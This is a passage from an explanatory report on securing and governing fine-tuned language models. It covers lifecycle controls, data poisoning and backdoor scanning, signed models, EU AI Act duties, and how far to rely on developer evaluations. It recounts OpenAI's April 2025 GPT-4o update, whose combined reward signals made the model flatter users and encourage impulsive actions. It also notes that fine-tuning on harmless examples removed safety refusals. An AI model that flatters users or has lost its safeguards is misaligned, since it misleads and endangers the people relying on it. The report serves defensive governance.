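| Training | Approved machines and restricted access | Settings, random seed, software versions, checkpoint hashes | Machine-learning engineer |
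| Testing | The task, refusals, prompt injections and leaks, compared with the starting model | All results, including failures | A tester who did not train the model |
| Release | Results against the agreed criteria | Signed decision and signed model | Release manager with the power to refuse |
| Operation | Logs, complaints and new vulnerability reports | Incident log, including any rollback | Operations lead |
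| Retirement | Remaining copies, access keys and products that use the model | Closed inventory entry and proof of deletion | Product owner |

The team should set its release criteria at the proposal stage, before it has results to defend. Booth and colleagues also suggest checking whether the model would make significant security decisions without a person involved.

**Starting model and adapters.** NIST gives high priority to verifying the integrity, origin and security of acquired models, datasets and "adaptation layers", which would include a downloaded LoRA adapter. The NSA and its partners suggest requiring a formal certificate that a supplier's models and data are free from known compromised data. Such a certificate offers limited assurance, because an honest supplier could easily miss 250 poisoned documents among billions of tokens. Booth and colleagues also recommend scanning every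 model for backdoors. Current scanners miss some kinds of backdoor, so the record should name the scanner and what it looked for.

**Data.** The NIST checks cover poisoning, bias, tampering and homogeneity. Homogeneity is easy to overlook, but narrow datasets did serious damage in Hsiung and colleagues' experiments. *AI Data Security* recommends signing the original dataset, having each person who changes it sign the new version, and recording the changes in a ledger that nobody can overwrite. If the model later produces a customer's name, the insurer can find out which version of the data contained it and who prepared that version. The ledger shouldn't hold the letters themselves, because the insurer may have to delete some of them.

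Booth and colleagues recommend including adversarial examples in both training and testing. The two sets need to be different, or a good score may show only that the model has learned the test examples.

**Training.** NIST recommends storing weights, training data and any reward model separately from one another. It also recommends considering whether to limit access to a model to people who may see the sensitive data it was trained on. That limit works for an internal tool but not for a model that writes to the public, so the insurer should remove medical and personal details from the data before training.

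Booth and colleagues recommend retesting whenever a team retrains a model or adds a data source, and the NSA and its partners recommend the same for new user feedback. A company that fine-tunes on customers' ratings every week should therefore budget for weekly tests of the complete application, not just the model.

**Release and operation.** The release manager needs the authority to delay a launch if the results are poor or the testers have doubts. After release, the operations lead logs and analyses inputs and outputs, and gives users a way to report problems. The logs can be as sensitive as the claims letters. The NSA and its partners recommend generally classifying a system's output at the same level as its input.

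NIST gives high priority to planning the response to a vulnerability, including when to return to an earlier version, but low priority to archiving each release. These priorities are inconsistent, because a team can't return to weights that it hasn't kept. The insurer should give both high priority. It should also have enough clerks to write the letters themselves if it has to stop using the model altogether.

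**Retirement.** The provider may set the retirement date for a hosted model, but the insurer has to set one for a model it runs itself. Someone then has to find every copy, including merged weights, backups and adapters on engineers' machines. The insurer should keep the test results and the inventory entry, because someone may discover a problem with the model's letters after it has been retired.

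### Signed models and component inventories

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing even one weight gives a different fingerprint, so the insurer can detect a changed file by comparing the hash of its download with the one the publisher announced. A digital signature also ties the hash to a secret key, so anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file.

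Booth and colleagues recommend hashing or signing a model, its components and its documentation, and signing later changes to the model. *AI Data Security* recommends signing the datasets used in fine-tuning with methods that would resist attacks by quantum computers.

A valid signature doesn't show that a model is safe. A publisher who tampers with an adapter can still sign it, and so can anyone who steals the publisher's key. Fine-tuning also changes the weights and therefore their hash, so the original signature no longer matches. The insurer has to sign the fine-tuned model with its own key, and its customers then rely on the insurer's checks.

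Some model file formats can run a program when someone opens the model, so an attacker can use a downloaded model to attack the developer's computer. NIST suggests considering safer formats but gives this low priority. A company that often downloads models from strangers should probably rank it higher.

A component inventory, or software bill of materials, lists what went into a release. For the insurer's model, it should include:

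- the starting model and every adapter, with their hashes
- each dataset version, including the test sets
- the training script, libraries and settings
- the system prompt, filters and tools in the finished application
- the test results and the name of the person who approved the release

Suppose a publisher announces that somebody tampered with one of its adapters. The insurer makes eight builds a year, and three of them used that adapter. If the team merged it into the weights in two of those builds, those two contain no separate adapter file. An inventory would let the insurer find all three builds in minutes by searching for the adapter's hash, instead of relying on engineers' memories or investigating every build.

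### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had become sycophantic, although nobody had attacked it. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The case is useful because OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of how the retrained model had passed its release process.

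According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company usually tested many small training changes separately, then combined them and evaluated the resulting model. The sycophantic update included changes to the use of feedback, memory and newer data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in reinforcement learning. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

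A simplified example with invented scores shows how that can happen. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on each of two signals that favour pleasing the user. A flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and one new signal has 20%, then

honest = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74

flattering = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66

If the team adds only one of the two signals, the honest answer scores higher than the flattering one. If the team adds both, the main signal has only 60% of the weight. The honest answer then scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72, so training favours flattery. Testing each change separately would not reveal this.

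The combined model generally did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk and the company's published rules for its models discouraged such behaviour. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals differed so clearly from those the company wanted.

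OpenAI trusted the good numbers over the testers' doubts and launched, a decision it later called "the wrong call". User approval was weak evidence in this case, since people tend to like flattery.

The response after release worked better:

1. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day.
2. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear.
3. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm.
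4. On Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI could do this because it had kept the old version and controlled every copy of the new one. A company that publishes its weights can't recall them. Most companies would also take longer to notice a problem because they have far fewer users than ChatGPT, which had 500 million a week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the insurer drafts 2,000 letters a day, a fault that affects one letter in 10,000 will appear about once every five days, and the clerk who sees it may not report it.

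OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over behavioural problems even when the metrics look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. The insurer could adopt the launch-blocking rule at almost no cost. The sycophancy tests are useful too, but they cover a failure OpenAI already knows about, and the company accepts that its evaluations won't catch everything.

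### Who answers for a fine-tuned model

Several companies may share responsibility for a fine-tuned model. Booth and colleagues suggest an agreement that states which company must carry out each security practice and how it will prove it has done so. The European Union's AI Act also assigns legal duties.

Most of the Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Providers must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, have further duties, such as evaluating safety and reporting incidents. Under the Act, a model is presumed to be in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

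The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July, explain when a company that modifies a model becomes its provider. The modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicative sign of this is that the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

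Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. Fine-tuning all the weights of a 70-billion-weight model on 100 million tokens therefore takes

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁶) = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

The table compares this with the three possible thresholds. The first row assumes that the developer trained the original on 15 trillion tokens.

| What the company knows | Threshold | Threshold ÷ this fine-tune |
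|---|---|---|
| The original's training compute | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 50,000 |
| Only that the original has systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | About 80,000 |
| Only that the original has no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² | About 800 |

In the first row, the number of weights cancels out, so the company would need 5 trillion tokens, a third as many as the original developer used. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the threshold, but it expects more to do so as companies use more computing power. It says its approach may change.

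The threshold exists partly because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change systemic risk. But small modifications can also have effects that are hard to foresee. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples undid the safety training of an 8-billion-weight model. If those examples averaged 500 tokens, the run took about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, and even the lowest threshold in the table is roughly 14 million times higher. The amount of computing is therefore a poor guide to whether a model has stopped refusing harmful requests, though it may be a fair guide to new capabilities.

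In principle, a small fine-tune that removed safeguards could count as a significant change in systemic risk. However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and the only example it gives is passing the one-third mark. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and new data. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on the duties for such models.

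Below the threshold, it is less clear who is responsible. According to *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, the guidelines imply that the original provider remains responsible, even for a modification it didn't make. Orrick sees an exception when a company sells the modified model under its own name or trademark. On that reading, a company that puts its own brand on a lightly tuned model could become its provider, which seems to conflict with the Commission's statement that only a significant change makes a company the provider. On a hosted service, it may also be unclear who made the modification. The Commission says that control of the weights may be an important factor, which would suggest that the service's operator did.

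The EU amended the Act in 2026, but the law firm DLA Piper says the rules for general-purpose models remain in place. The European Commission also repeats the one-third criterion in answers written after it proposed the amendment. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

The amendment did delay the rules for high-risk AI systems, which matter to many companies that fine-tune. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the duties for uses such as recruitment and education now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI safety components in regulated products on 2 August 2028. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) explains that modifying a high-risk system can also make a company a provider, separately from the rules for general-purpose models. If the insurer turned its letter-writing model into a tool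 for ranking job applicants, it could face these duties even though the fine-tune used very little computing power.

### How far to rely on the original developer's evaluation

The original developer usually has more money, expertise and computing power for tests than a company that fine-tunes its model. It may have hired specialists to check whether the model can help with weapons or cyberattacks, and an insurer fine-tuning the model could hardly repeat those tests. NIST encourages organisations to reuse components that have already had security checks. Most fine-tunes add little knowledge, so findings about what the original model can do will often still hold for the fine-tuned version, especially if the model was tested with its safeguards switched off.

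The original developer's evaluation is hardest to rely on for refusals, prompt injection and private data, because fine-tuning disturbs these behaviours most often. Khan and colleagues' study of 100 models is evidence against relying on it there. The developer also can't test data it has never seen or an application that doesn't yet exist. If it evaluated the model on a hosted service, some of the safety it measured may have come from filters that a company running the weights itself won't have.

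The insurer can therefore use the developer's report to decide what to test and to judge how capable the model is, but not as proof that its own fine-tuned version still refuses harmful requests or ignores instructions in a customer's letter. If fine-tuning adds a dangerous capability, as training on cyberattack instructions might, the developer's findings about capability may also be out of date.

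Security testing is expensive, so a small firm may be tempted to attach the original developer's report instead of testing its fine-tuned model. A customer can guard against this by asking in the contract for test results that include the hash of the model it is buying.
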